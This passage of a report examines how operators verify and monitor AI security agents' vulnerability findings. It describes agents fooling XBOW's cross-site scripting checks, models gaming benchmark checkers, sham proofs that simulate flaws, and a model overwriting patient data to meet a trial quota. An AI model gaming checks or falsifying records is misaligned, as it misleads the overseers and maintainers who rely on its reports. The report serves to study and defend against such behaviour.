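There is strong evidence that maintainers are overloaded. Alpha-Omega reports 88,601 new CVE records by 29 October 2026, more than double the number by the same date a year earlier, and notes that most people who handle reports for open-source projects are unpaid. An ImageMagick maintainer in the GitHub pilot said that reading and understanding one report used to take 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, Anthropic's 5,087 reports would take about 2,500 to 5,100 hours to read and understand, not including the time needed to write fixes.

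Some volunteers have stopped work for a while. The OpenJS Foundation, which issues CVE records for JavaScript projects, paused all its security operations from 17 September to 6 October. Gascón (2026) explains in *Newsletter #017* that the foundation wanted to show that taking a break is fine. It published no CVE records during the pause, but September was still its busiest month so far, with 34 records. VulnCheck criticised Anthropic's lack of fixes over a two-month period that included this pause.

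Patches come faster when the organisation that runs the search also owns the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Claude Mythos Preview. Companies using another Anthropic product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Anthropic published both figures but not the number of findings left unfixed, so we can't calculate a fix rate. Still, the figures suggest that the shortage of patches in open-source projects has more to do with who has to write them than with the quality of the findings.

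The longer a finding sits in the queue, the more likely it is that somebody else will report it first, making an accurate finding a duplicate. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

### No evidence of gaming

These figures don't show that Anthropic's agents gamed their counts, and neither Anthropic nor VulnCheck has published a comparison of the agents' behaviour with and without scoring. Even without gaming, thousands of parallel sessions would produce duplicate reports, and reports would still wait for volunteer maintainers.

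Any over-reporting here would come from how Anthropic describes the findings rather than from its agents. Anthropic discloses that OSS Scanner reports are unreviewed, and projects have to sign up to get them. But its email to curl called all 45 findings security vulnerabilities, and its dashboard also calls 3,225 reports vulnerabilities, though no outside firm had checked them. The dashboard gives the caveats further on, so a reader who stops at the headline will come away with too high a number.

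### A pilot that checked findings first

GitHub and Microsoft did more work on their findings before reporting them. In the pilot that Wolf and Cochran describe, thousands of raw findings became 99 private reports to six projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security lab removed duplicates. According to 商傳媒, seven Microsoft researchers then checked the findings by hand and worked out fixes, which took about two days per project. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 56% of the reported flaws, compared with 12.4% of those Anthropic reported.

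Much of that difference may come from the definition of a fix. Only 14 of the pilot's 55 fixes had reached an official release. On the dashboard, Anthropic describes a patched flaw as one for which the maintainer has created and released a fix, but its glossary requires only that a patch has landed. The pilot's comparable figure is 14%, slightly above Anthropic's 12.4%, if Anthropic counts only released fixes, and 56% if it counts every patch that has landed.

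The pilot also had easier conditions. All six projects came from a GitHub programme that funds open-source security, and the maintainers received suggested fixes that people had checked. Microsoft announced a new security model at the same time, so it had a reason to present the results favourably. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the 55 fixes are less than 3% of the raw findings, close to Anthropic's 1.7%. Checking the findings first may have helped mainly by giving maintainers 99 reports to read instead of thousands.

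### One agent on a bug bounty platform

On a bug bounty platform, companies pay outsiders who report flaws in their systems and decide what happens to each report. FireCompass (2026) ran its AI agent on one such platform, HackerOne, for a quarter and published its own figures in a post that advertises the agent. A person checked each finding before FireCompass submitted it.

The receiving companies marked 58 of the 150 reports as duplicates and 49 as "informative", which FireCompass describes as real behaviour that didn't qualify for a reward. They accepted 19, six of which were already resolved, and marked six as not applicable. The other 18 were still pending.

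FireCompass gives an acceptance rate of 12.7%, but says that 51.3% of its reports described real vulnerabilities. The higher figure counts duplicates as well as accepted reports, and assumes that every duplicate matched a valid earlier report. FireCompass concludes that the agent was limited by speed, not skill, because rivals had reported the same flaws first. That is a fair point about the agent's ability, but the duplicates gave the companies no new information.

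If we exclude pending reports and count informative ones as real, roughly as Anthropic's definition would, the agent was right 95% of the time. The companies accepted 14% of the same reports as new vulnerabilities, a gap nearly as wide as curl's.

| Findings | Real fault of any kind | Accepted as new vulnerability | Fixed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dashboard | 94.2% of 6,376 reviewed | No figure | 12.4% of 5,087 reports |
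| curl's batch from OSS Scanner | 91% of 45 | 11% of 45 | About 67% of 45, mostly ordinary bugs |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot | All 99, according to its own reviewers | No figure | 56% of 99, with 14% released |
| FireCompass's agent (vendor's figures) | 95% of 132 decided | 14% of 132 | 5% of 132 |

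## What counts as proof that a finding is real?

Maintainers can take months to confirm whether a finding is real, so an operator who wants to know sooner has to rely on a validator. The table ranks six kinds of check from strongest to weakest. The order is approximate, since a carelessly built check can be worse than a careful one of a lower-ranked kind.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
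|---|---|---|
| The agent returns a planted secret | The agent got past whatever protected the secret | Whether the software was meant to allow that |
| A sanitizer catches a crash | The program misused memory on this input | Whether an attacker could send the input and gain from it |
| The proof works on the vulnerable version but not the patched one | Some change between the versions stops the proof | Whether the proof used the flaw it claims to |
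| The proof works on untouched code | The result doesn't depend on the agent's edits | Whether the result shows a vulnerability |
| A second model fails to disprove the finding | That model found no convincing objection | Whether there is one |
| The agent says so | The agent suspects a flaw | Everything else |

### A secret the agent cannot guess

Suppose a photo-sharing site uses the picture library from the earlier example. The operator sets up a test copy of the site and puts a file containing a long random string on its server, where no visitor should be able to read it. The agent can only send requests to the site, as a visitor would, so if it returns the string, it must have got past the site's protection. The agent has almost no chance of guessing the string. A common type of random identifier has 122 random bits, so a billion guesses would have about a 1 in 5 × 10²⁷ chance of including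 the right one.

Capture-the-flag contests work this way, and *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to other kinds of attack. To prove that it can run code on a server, the agent must make the server run a script that writes the secret to a particular file. To prove that it can bypass a login, it must return a secret that appears only when a request without a login reaches a protected page. If the agent claims it can trick a server into contacting an internal machine, that machine must receive the secret from the server itself. The first version of CVE-Bench lacked this last condition.

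The planted values must be kept from the agent, and results from one attempt must not carry over to the next. In *Ulysses* (2026), which covers attacks on web applications, only the checking program has access to the planted values, and it reports only whether the agent's answer matches. The tool in *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) deletes certain marker files before each attempt, so a file left over from one attempt can't make the next one look successful.

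Even a returned secret doesn't show why the protection failed. Dolan-Gavitt warns operators to change default passwords before a test, because otherwise agents log in as the administrator and collect the secret. Two returned secrets may come from the same flaw. The method works best for flaws that expose or change data. For denial of service, Antiproof checks only whether the target has crashed or stopped responding, so it might also accept the kind of flooding that CVE-Bench wrongly counted as success.

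### A crash caught by a sanitizer

Antiproof proved crashes much more often than working attacks. In a scan of 50 open-source projects, it produced 17,574 candidates. It had a proof that crashed a specially prepared copy of the program for 1,212 of these, and a proof that gave an attacker some new ability for 510, or 42% as many. That share varied widely between projects. It was 49 out of 56 for vLLM, which runs language models, and 3 out of 180 for the operating system FreeBSD.

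The other 702 crashes may still be dangerous. The agent may have failed to find the right attack, or the model's safety rules may have stopped it from trying. Shakevsky and colleagues stress that a rejected proof shows only that that proof failed. But a test program can feed a function input that no attacker could deliver, and reading one byte too many may be of no use to an attacker. For flaws that don't involve memory, Antiproof adds its own statements that crash the program when it breaks a security rule. Such a crash is evidence of a real flaw only if the rule is sound.

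The 510 stronger proofs aren't verified outcomes either. The team had time to select only 100 findings for manual review and disclosure, and had received 12 CVE records by the time it published.

### Comparing two versions

CyberGym's scores are based on comparing a vulnerable version of a program with a repaired one. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) examined one run of the model GLM-5.3 on all 1,507 tasks. The model passed 1,286, but 89 of those passes triggered a different flaw from the intended one, and another 10 had too little evidence to tell. Counting only passes confirmed to trigger the intended flaw would lower the score from 85.3% to 78.8%.

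In one task, the intended flaw was in the part of HarfBuzz, a text-display library, that reads certain substitution tables. The model's input instead crashed the code that reads a font format. The input passed because the repaired version happened to fix that second flaw too. An operator searching for vulnerabilities would welcome this finding, but it isn't what the benchmark's score is supposed to measure.

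Such passes need not be gaming. In 110 tasks, the description and the patch both pointed to a different flaw from the one in the benchmark's own crash report, so an agent that followed its instructions could find the wrong flaw. The test can also reject correct proofs when a patch is incomplete. Of the 149 inputs that crashed both versions, 20 triggered the intended flaw. These figures are provisional because an AI model made most of the harder judgements about which flaw an input had triggered, and nobody has independently checked them.

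A patch can also block a proof that never reached the flaw. *PoCo* (2025), on exploits for smart contracts, gives the example of an attack that needs steps A and B. If the agent's proof completes only step A and the patch removes that step, the proof stops working and the test wrongly accepts it. Such a false pass can mislead the agent as well as the operator. *CyberBinGym* (2026) describes a task on the network software Open vSwitch in which the Kimi model concentrated on a crash that gave an attacker no useful control. The crash test's results didn't show that this was the wrong crash to pursue. OpenAI's Codex found the intended memory flaw and exploited it.

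Still, many proofs fail even this imperfect test. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) examined a published collection of 102 AI-generated attempts to reproduce known vulnerabilities. Chen ran 30 apparently successful proofs against patched software, and 20 still "worked". One supposedly demonstrated a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, but it passed an empty pointer to a function, which crashes any version. According to a comment in its code, it simulated the vulnerability. Chen also ran 19 proofs with harmless input, and seven still reported success.

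Many of the scripts print a message when their own checks indicate that they have triggered the flaw. The message appeared for 6 of the 10 proofs that stopped working on the patched version and for 11 of the 20 that still worked, so it barely helped distinguish the two groups. The count of 20 may be somewhat too high, because the package sources for some old systems no longer supplied the fix, so the "patched" version may not have been patched. All the cases come from one collection, and Chen calls the results exploratory.

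A newly discovered flaw has no patched version to compare against. An operator can ask the agent for a patch, but then the agent supplies both the proof and the patch used to test it. A patch that made the picture library reject every file would stop any proof from working. Cloudflare therefore runs the test before and after applying the agent's patch, and a person reviews the patch before anyone merges it. Even a sensible patch may leave the flaw open to other attacks. In *P2Patch* (2026), which covers 101 known vulnerabilities, an AI attacker got around patches that had already been accepted in 41% of runs.

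### Who runs the proof?

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports a careful version of the two-version test. A proof had to work on the original program, stop working after the patch, and work again once the agent removed the patch. All 23 patches passed. But the researchers relied on output the agent had copied down and didn't rerun the tests, so the results are only as trustworthy as the agent's report.

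The remedy is for the operator's own system to run the proof on untouched code. *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between agents: one checks the facts in a bug report, another writes a proof, and a third reruns the proof and examines the result. The system produced 37% more valid proofs for real bugs than general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and rejected 9.7 times as many false reports. It found 121 new bugs from over 2,000 reports on 12 large systems, including Firefox and SQLite. Developers confirmed 108 of these bugs and fixed 92. Not all of them are vulnerabilities, but the developers' confirmations are better evidence than the system's own results.

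Rerunning a sham proof doesn't expose it, because it will produce the same result again. *PoC-Gym* (2026) tested AI-written exploits for 20 known Java vulnerabilities and found that many looked valid when they ran, but some had the expected result written into them or simulated the flaw. The researchers detected these by recording which code the program executed and checking whether it included the known vulnerable location. In a search for unknown flaws, a validator could at least check that the proof executes the code the agent blames.

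A simulated proof may be gaming, or it may be a genuine attempt by a model that can't work out how to trigger the flaw.

### Second opinions and the agent's own word

A second model can examine claims that no program can test. In Microsoft's system, some agents argue for and against each finding, and others then try to prove it by running the code. Microsoft treats a finding as more credible if the opposing agent can't refute it. That is reasonable only if the opposing agent usually refutes false findings, but model judges also make errors.

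tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, reports on a bug bounty bot whose makers added an agent with the sole task of disproving findings. The share of false findings fell from 80% to 60%. This is a bigger improvement than it sounds. Out of 100 findings, 20 were real and 80 false. For 60% of the remainder to be false, at most 30 false findings can have survived, so the agent removed at least 50 of the 80. Most of what it let through was still wrong, though.

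An agent's own claim is the weakest evidence, even when the agent has run commands and seen real output. Dolan-Gavitt describes a case where a quoting mistake in a command made an agent read the password file on its own machine instead of the target's. The file was real, but the agent hadn't broken into the target.

### How XBOW checks its agents

XBOW asks its agents for evidence that ordinary code can verify. Dolan-Gavitt described the system at the Black Hat security conference in 2025. An agent that claims it can insert commands into a database query has to supply two web requests, one that makes the database pause for one second and one that makes it pause for five. XBOW sends both requests itself and measures the difference in response time, which avoids the mistake in the old CVE-Bench check.

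To prove cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a script in a visitor's browser, the agent supplies a web address. XBOW opens it in an automated browser and checks whether a message appears on the target site. This check doesn't need the site owner's cooperation, so XBOW can use it for bug bounties, where it can't plant a secret on the server.

Requiring stronger evidence reduces false alarms but misses more real flaws. For example, to check whether an agent can read a server's files, XBOW can ask for a request that returns the server's password file, or for a program that takes any file name and returns that file from the server. The program is much harder to fake, but requiring it would exclude a flaw that exposes only one folder, even if that folder contains customers' records.

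XBOW tried this at scale on web applications from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software. It planted secrets where it could and attacked each application 100 times for each of several kinds of flaw. By the time of the talk, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities, and 22 had received CVE records. The slides list another 154 as pending, which adds up to 176, so one of the numbers is slightly off. About 650 more findings were still waiting to be reported, because locating maintainers and sending them reports was the hardest part to automate.

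The talk's title includes the claim "zero false positives", but the slides omit the number of reports that maintainers rejected. The 22 CVE records show that the system finds real vulnerabilities, but most reports are pending, so the records can't establish that it raises no false alarms.

On three occasions, an agent satisfied XBOW's check for cross-site scripting without a real flaw:

- The check didn't test whether the agent had supplied an ordinary web address.
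- The automated browser had a standard barrier between websites switched off, and the check didn't test whether the target site had really produced the message.
- The check accepted a particular message in the browser's log without testing whether an injected script had written it.

Dolan-Gavitt describes all three as cheating, though an agent might have met the third condition by accident. None of these checks used a planted secret, a method Dolan-Gavitt considers fairly robust against such tricks. The weakness matters because XBOW relied on the check that agents fooled to confirm cross-site scripting, which made up about 52% of the vulnerabilities it reported. Dolan-Gavitt doesn't suggest that any of those reports relied on the three gaps.

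### Cloudflare's pipeline

Cloudflare combines several kinds of check. After an agent states its threat model and files a finding, ordinary code confirms that the cited files exist and that the agent's test and patch are in a valid format. This step would catch a report that cites a nonexistent file, but it doesn't test whether the report's claim is true.

Next, the separate validator tries to disprove the claim. Cloudflare treats any finding without a working proof as fake. The remaining findings go to a second system, where a different model helps remove duplicates and assesses whether an attacker could reach the flaw in the company's live services. In June 2026, the totals were as follows.

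| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates | 20,799 |
| Survived the first system's validation | 12,057 |
| Total after adding findings from another source | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Set aside as misfiled or low-risk | 1,154 |
| Sent to engineering teams | 7,245 |

About 58% of the candidates survived validation, but 39% of the combined pool were duplicates, either of other findings or of problems the company already had on file. The number of validated findings was therefore much higher than the number of new flaws.

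Cloudflare doesn't say how many of the 7,245 the engineering teams confirmed. It reports that its validator's rejection rate fell from 40% to 11%, and attributes the fall to the better background information agents now receive. That may well be right, but the rate would also fall if the validator had become too lenient. Using a different model for the second pass should catch some of the first model's mistakes, but not mistakes both models make, and Cloudflare doesn't say how often that happens.

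Requiring proof of every finding also discards real flaws. Cloudflare's agents requested tools they lacked 25,472 times across 128 code repositories. One asked for a FreeBSD machine to confirm a proof. If such a request goes unanswered, the agent may have found a real flaw that it can't prove. Cloudflare doesn't claim to know how many flaws it misses.

### How well do automatic checks hold up?

XBOW's three gaps are not unusual. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without doing the work. The models couldn't see the checking code but still gamed 323 tasks (16%), including 13 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark. One task was to write a program that diagnoses failing disks. The agent's program ignored the diagnostic data and based its reports on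 file names, which showed which disks were healthy. Because the researchers told the models to cheat, these figures measure how weak the checks are, not how often agents cheat unprompted.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026), by several of the same researchers, gives much higher figures. It reports that agents could game 409 of 1,860 tasks, including 47 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0. But it lists the same three models and the same 3,632 successful cheats as the June paper, so it looks like a recount, not an independent audit. The whole increase is in the Terminal Bench family, whose collections share some tasks. Handling the shared tasks differently might explain the increase, but neither paper gives a reason for it. The share of Terminal Bench 2.0 tasks that agents could game is therefore between 15% and 53%.

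Both teams then tried to repair the checks automatically. One model attacks a check, a second patches it to block the attack, and a third tries to solve the task honestly to make sure the patched check still accepts real solutions. The process repeats until the attacker fails or the budget runs out.

The June experiments show why the third role matters. For KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips, the loop cut the success rate of attacks based on published exploits from 62% to 0%. But to save time, Zhong and colleagues had tested the patches against only one reference solution for each task, and the final check rejected every honest solution in their evaluation. After they relaxed two of its rules, it accepted 98% of one model's honest attempts and still blocked all the attacks. Terminal Bench was harder to repair. The success rate of a stronger model's own attacks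 fell from 39% to 17%, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%.

In October, the researchers moved the checking code to a separate environment and copied over only the files it needed. They then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair. The table gives the results on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, with Claude Opus 5 as the test model.

| Share of attempts that passed | Original check | After separation | After repair |
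|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with hints from published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks by a model that could read the check | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation alone stopped most of the published exploits, which supports running a security agent's proof on a clean copy that the agent can't touch. Separation helped little once the attacker could read the check, and even the repaired checks failed against 63.1% of those attacks. Operators who publish a validator's code, or leave it where agents can find it, should expect much less protection. This is less of a problem for a planted secret, because knowing how the check works doesn't reveal the secret.

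Some checks can't be fixed because the evidence they need is unavailable. In one Terminal Bench task, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the test environment, the result looks exactly like an ordinary deletion.

### What no automatic check settles

A planted secret can show that an agent read a file, but not that the software should have prevented it. Dolan-Gavitt gives the example of applications for home storage devices. Many of these deliberately let users read any file on the device, so an agent can use one to read the secret without having found a vulnerability.

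The same problem arises with business logic, the rules about who may do what in an application. Whether a manager may open an employee's expense claims depends on the company. A person who knows the rule can turn it into a test by placing a secret in a record that the agent's account shouldn't be able to open. XBOW's staff planted secrets by hand this way, and an agent found a flaw that let it bypass the permissions in Redmine, a project-management system.

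Companies want to automate this step too. According to *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?*, XBOW checks complex business-logic findings against a generated threat model, and Antiproof and Cloudflare use AI models to write threat models. If the threat model is wrong about what the software is supposed to prevent, every later check can work correctly and still approve a finding that the maintainer will reject. The curl batch consisted mostly of real bugs that weren't vulnerabilities, so proofs alone would not have made those findings valid.

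Importance also depends on facts outside the code, such as who uses the software and what it protects. Cloudflare's second system searches the company's configuration and internal documents to separate flaws attackers could exploit now from those they could exploit only if something else changed. That is still a model's judgement, and maintainers can be wrong too. Shakevsky and colleagues note that maintainers sometimes dismiss a flaw as out of scope while attackers are exploiting it, and cite attacks on AI workloads reported in 2024. Another proof of concept wouldn't resolve such a dispute, because both sides may already agree on what the exploit does.

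## How should a monitor set reported counts against verified outcomes?

A validator judges one finding at a time, so it can't reveal that an agent has begun to file twice as many weak reports as it did last month. To detect this change, an operator has to keep every report, record its outcome, and compare the number of reports with their outcomes over many sessions.

### One row per finding

| Field | Who writes it | Why the monitor needs it |
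|---|---|---|
| Session, budget and full instructions | The system that runs the agent | To count findings per session and spot changes in wording |
| Agent version and target version | The system that runs the agent | To compare like with like and rerun proofs |
| Claimed cause, location and severity | The agent | To compare claims with later verdicts |
| Evidence | The agent cites it and the system keeps a copy | To let a reviewer check the claim |
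| Every verdict, with author and date | The validator, triager or maintainer | To show who confirmed what, and when |
| Links to duplicates | The triager | To count causes as well as reports |
| Withdrawal, with the reason | The operator | To separate mistakes from corrections |

The monitor should also record sessions that find nothing, in a separate table, because it can't calculate findings per session without them. Cloudflare warns that a temporary error at the model provider can arrive as ordinary text in a response marked successful. The system may then log a failed session as one that searched properly and found nothing.

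Reviewers can work faster if the evidence field links each claim to the exact command and output that support it. *Beyond Automation* (2026) studied penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system. Twenty testers who worked with AI models left 2,250 files of logs and results. The evidence for a single finding was often spread across several of these files, and some reports attached a real vulnerability to the wrong machine.

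A security agent should be able to report vulnerabilities but never to edit the verdicts on whether they are real. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) includes a scenario in which an agent could edit the data behind its own score. The agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. The model MiniMax-M2.7 described the other 25 patients' test results as data entry errors, without any evidence, and overwrote them with values that qualified. A security agent that could edit verdicts could similarly change its rejected findings to verified ones.

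Nobody should delete or overwrite anything in the record either. In the picture library example, the triager confirmed the colour-table flaw, and the maintainer later called it a duplicate. The record should keep both verdicts, because if the second replaced the first, the operator couldn't see that the two disagreed or work out what the confirmation rate was before the maintainer's verdict. When a later session finds the same flaw, Cloudflare's system uses a stable key to reopen the existing record instead of creating a new one.

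Each verdict needs both the date someone gave it and the date someone entered it. Garrity found in September that Anthropic had updated its public ledger only in two large batches, so a finding's listed disclosure date could differ from the day its details appeared.

### What a sealed ledger can prove

An operator can follow all these rules and still edit the record before showing it to anyone. Publishing the record from the start would prevent this, but would also reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. Anthropic uses hash commitments to address this problem.

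A hash function turns a document of any length into a code of fixed length, here 512 bits. Changing one letter produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the code, or to write a second document with the same code. Anthropic publishes the code early and keeps the document private while the maintainer works on a fix. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the document, and anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches.

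The sealed document includes the target's version, the flaw's location, the steps to reproduce it, a hash of the proof of concept, and the severity ratings at the time. If an outside firm later lowers its rating, the public page shows the new rating, but the document still contains the old one. Anthropic therefore can't quietly change its original claim once the document's hash is public.

The hash alone doesn't stop anyone from removing an entry. Anthropic promises never to remove hashes, and outsiders can check this by saving copies of the list and looking for missing entries. Outsiders also need saved copies to check the ledger's dates, because the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash.

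A hash commitment also does not show whether a finding is real, since an operator can commit to a false one. It also does not reveal findings that the operator never entered. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, noticed in June that the ledger lacked CVE-2026-4747, the only CVE record in the project's launch announcement. Anthropic's dashboard now lists it. Garrity could spot the gap only because Anthropic had already announced the flaw.

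Anthropic's catch-all "withdrawn" label is less useful for a monitor. Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries in September, but that total doesn't show how many were mistakes. An operator's own record should list retractions, already known flaws and edited entries separately.

### What to calculate

From these rows, a monitor can calculate six measures:

- confirmed findings per session
- the confirmation rate
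- distinct causes per report
- the share of severity ratings that reviewers lower
- the share of findings that the operator withdraws as mistaken
- the share of reports that maintainers have fixed by a given age

The confirmation rate depends on how the operator treats undecided findings. If reviewers examine 100 findings, confirm 60, reject 20 and can't settle the other 20, the rate is 75% if the operator excludes the undecided findings and 60% if the operator includes them. When Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) compared 24 combinations of models and agent software in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, they counted a finding against the agent if it remained uncertain or if something blocked the proof. A monitor should do the same, or at least report both rates, because otherwise an agent could protect its rate by making claims that nobody can settle.

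Severity figures depend on which findings the operator includes. On Anthropic's November dashboard, outside firms agreed with Claude's exact severity rating for 88% of 1,868 findings. Of the findings Claude rated high or critical, the firms also rated 96% high or critical, compared with 62.4% in May. Claude's ratings may have improved, but the November figures cover only findings that reached the ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to serious ones, so many findings that firms downgraded may be missing. To measure exaggeration, a monitor has to include every finding that a reviewer rated, whether or not anyone reported it.

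The November figures help show whether Claude exaggerates in general, which the May figures left open. The firms raised 56 ratings and lowered 169, including 132 of the 302 that Claude had set at critical. But among the 404 it had set at medium, they raised 35 and lowered only two. That looks more like ordinary error, in which extreme ratings tend to be too extreme, than a habit of overstating everything. The selection of serious findings could also have produced part of this pattern.

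### Comparing reports of the same age

Fixes take time, so old reports nearly always look better than new ones. Suppose maintainers fix 5% of an agent's reports within 30 days, 20% within 90 days and 40% within 180 days. The operator then switches to a new version of the agent whose reports are exactly as good. When the old version's reports are 180 days old and the new version's are 30 days old, the old version has a fix rate of 40% and the new version has a fix rate of 5%.

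| Agent | Reports | Fixed by day 30 | Fixed by day 90 | Fixed by day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 100 | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 40 (40%) |
| New version | 300 | 15 (5%) | Too early | Too early |

At 30 days, the two versions have the same share of reports fixed, but today's totals make the new version look eight times worse, with 5% fixed compared with 40% for the old one. The combined share has also fallen from 40% to 14%, only because the operator sent more reports.

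A ten-day-old report should stay out of the 30-day column even if the maintainer has already fixed it, because counting recent reports only when they have been fixed would inflate the share. The comparison also has to use the record as it stood on day 30 for both versions, so the record must keep every verdict and its date.

Counts of duplicates, downgrades and withdrawals mislead in the opposite direction. These problems also take time to emerge, as Anthropic's duplicates did, so a new agent's record looks cleaner than it will later.

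An operator can also distort the comparison by choosing when to start tracking a finding. If tracking starts when the operator sends a report, the operator can hold back doubtful findings indefinitely without lowering any rate. Tracking from the day of discovery as well reveals the findings that were held back.

### When the prompt changes

Suppose an operator runs 40 sessions, changes the prompt to ask for as many vulnerabilities as possible, and runs another 40. Reviewers check every report.

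| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 40 | 40 |
| Reports | 200 | 400 |
| Confirmed findings | 120 | 128 |
| Reports per session | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Confirmed findings per session | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Confirmation rate | 60% | 32% |

The extra 200 reports came with only eight extra confirmed findings, a yield of 4%, and a difference of eight could easily be luck. If each review takes half an hour, the operator pays for 100 more hours of work. Someone who sees only the reported count will conclude that the agent has become twice as productive.

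To find out whether the fall in the confirmation rate could also be luck, start by assuming that the true rate never changed. The best estimate of that rate is 248 confirmed out of 600, or 41.3%. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then

√(0.413 × 0.587 × (1/200 + 1/400)) = 0.043

The observed difference is 0.28, so z = 0.28/0.043, or about 6.6 standard errors. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

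That calculation assumes the findings are independent, but one misunderstanding can produce a dozen false reports in a single session. If the 600 reports contain only as much information as 150 independent ones, z falls to 3.3. That is still strong evidence of a change, but comparing whole sessions would be safer.

### Control charts for slow drift

Many changes are more gradual and have no obvious date. Factories have long used control charts to detect such changes. A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits it should rarely cross unless something has changed. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) lists the p chart as the standard type for proportions such as a confirmation rate.

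Suppose the operator groups checked findings into batches of 50 and the normal confirmation rate is 60%. Chance alone would make the rate vary between batches with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or 6.9 percentage points. The usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the normal rate, here about 39% and 81%. If the underlying rate fell to 32%, the first batch after the fall would probably trigger an alarm.

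A fall to 53% could go unnoticed for a long time, because the chart judges each batch separately and 53% is well within the limits. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls instead. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) credits the method to a 1954 paper by Page. To detect a fall, the operator calculates after each batch

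Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + (μ₀ − Xᵢ) − K)

Here μ₀ is the normal rate, Xᵢ is the rate in the latest batch, and K is an allowance for chance variation, often half a standard deviation. The sum starts at zero and can't go below it. The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a threshold, often five standard deviations. In the example, K is 3.5 points and the threshold is about 35 points. If the true rate falls to 53%, batches will average 7 points below normal, and each will add about 3.5 points to the sum after K is subtracted, so the alarm should sound after about ten batches.

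According to figures from JMP, a maker of statistics software, a standard chart would take about 44 batches on average to detect the same fall. For a shift half that size, a standard chart takes an average of 155 batches and a CUSUM takes 38. The standard chart is faster only for shifts of more than about 2.5 standard deviations, so it makes sense to use both. These averages are approximate when the charts track proportions.

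If the rate falls by one percentage point per batch, and we ignore random variation, the CUSUM signals an alarm at batch 12, when the rate is 48%. The p chart doesn't signal one until batch 21.

The normal rate should come from a period that people have examined closely. If an operator recalculates it every month from recent results, a slow decline will lower the normal rate and be harder to detect. More charts also mean more false alarms. If each of the six measures gives a false alarm once in 370 batches on average, and the alarms are independent, the operator will get one about every 62 batches. ASTM, a standards organisation, gives a similar warning about applying several rules to one chart.

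### Innocent reasons for an alarm

An alarm shows that something changed, but not that the agent is gaming the count. The agent may have moved on to harder or better-tested software, where a larger share of its suspicions will be wrong. The operator can check this by comparing results on the same version of the same target.

The new prompt may also have loosened the search. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran four models on one production system's code, first with a minimal prompt and then with a detailed one that described vulnerability types and common false alarms. With the detailed prompt, GLM-5.1's false-report rate rose from 13.3% to 28.4%. A monitor that tracked only the confirmation rate would have raised an alarm, even though confirmed vulnerabilities also rose, from 30.5 to 71.5 per run. About 63% of the extra reports were real, compared with 4% in the invented example. For the other three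 models, the detailed prompt increased confirmed vulnerabilities and lowered the false-report rate.

These are averages of only two runs, and results varied considerably between runs. With the minimal prompt, a model's yield could shift by a third from one run to the next. If an operator compares one session before a change with one session after it, the difference will often be due to chance.

A review backlog can also lower the confirmation rate, even if the agent hasn't changed. If reviewers start with the most convincing findings, the rate will fall as they work down the queue. Reviewers can also become stricter, as curl's maintainers have. To test for that, the operator can mix some old findings in with the new ones, without telling reviewers which are which, and see whether the old findings still pass.

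If none of this explains the alarm, someone has to read the transcripts and look for the kinds of cheating that evaluators found in automatically scored tests.

### Changing only the measure

The best way to separate gaming from the innocent explanations is to run the same agent on the same targets and change only the scoring measure stated in the instructions. In one group of sessions, the instructions would not mention scoring.

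The operator would promise a second group a point for every report, and a third group a point for every finding that independent reviewers confirm. The operator should randomly assign a wording to each session. Every session should have the same budget, a fresh copy of the target and no access to other agents' notes, and the reviewers shouldn't know which wording produced a finding.

If false, planted and repeated findings are more common when every report earns a point, the agent is responding to the score. Some of the increase could still be a reasonable reading of the instructions, since the agent might fairly include its weaker suspicions under that rule. The agent should therefore state its confidence in each finding. Extra false findings that it presents as certain look much more like gaming than extra findings that it labels as doubtful, which reflect a looser search.

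Some of the targets should be ones where an agent is unlikely to get an honest result, because the pressure to invent one is greatest there. *CoffeeBench* (2026), which has agents run businesses in a simulated coffee market, applied this idea by setting revenue and profit targets higher than the models had reached without a target.

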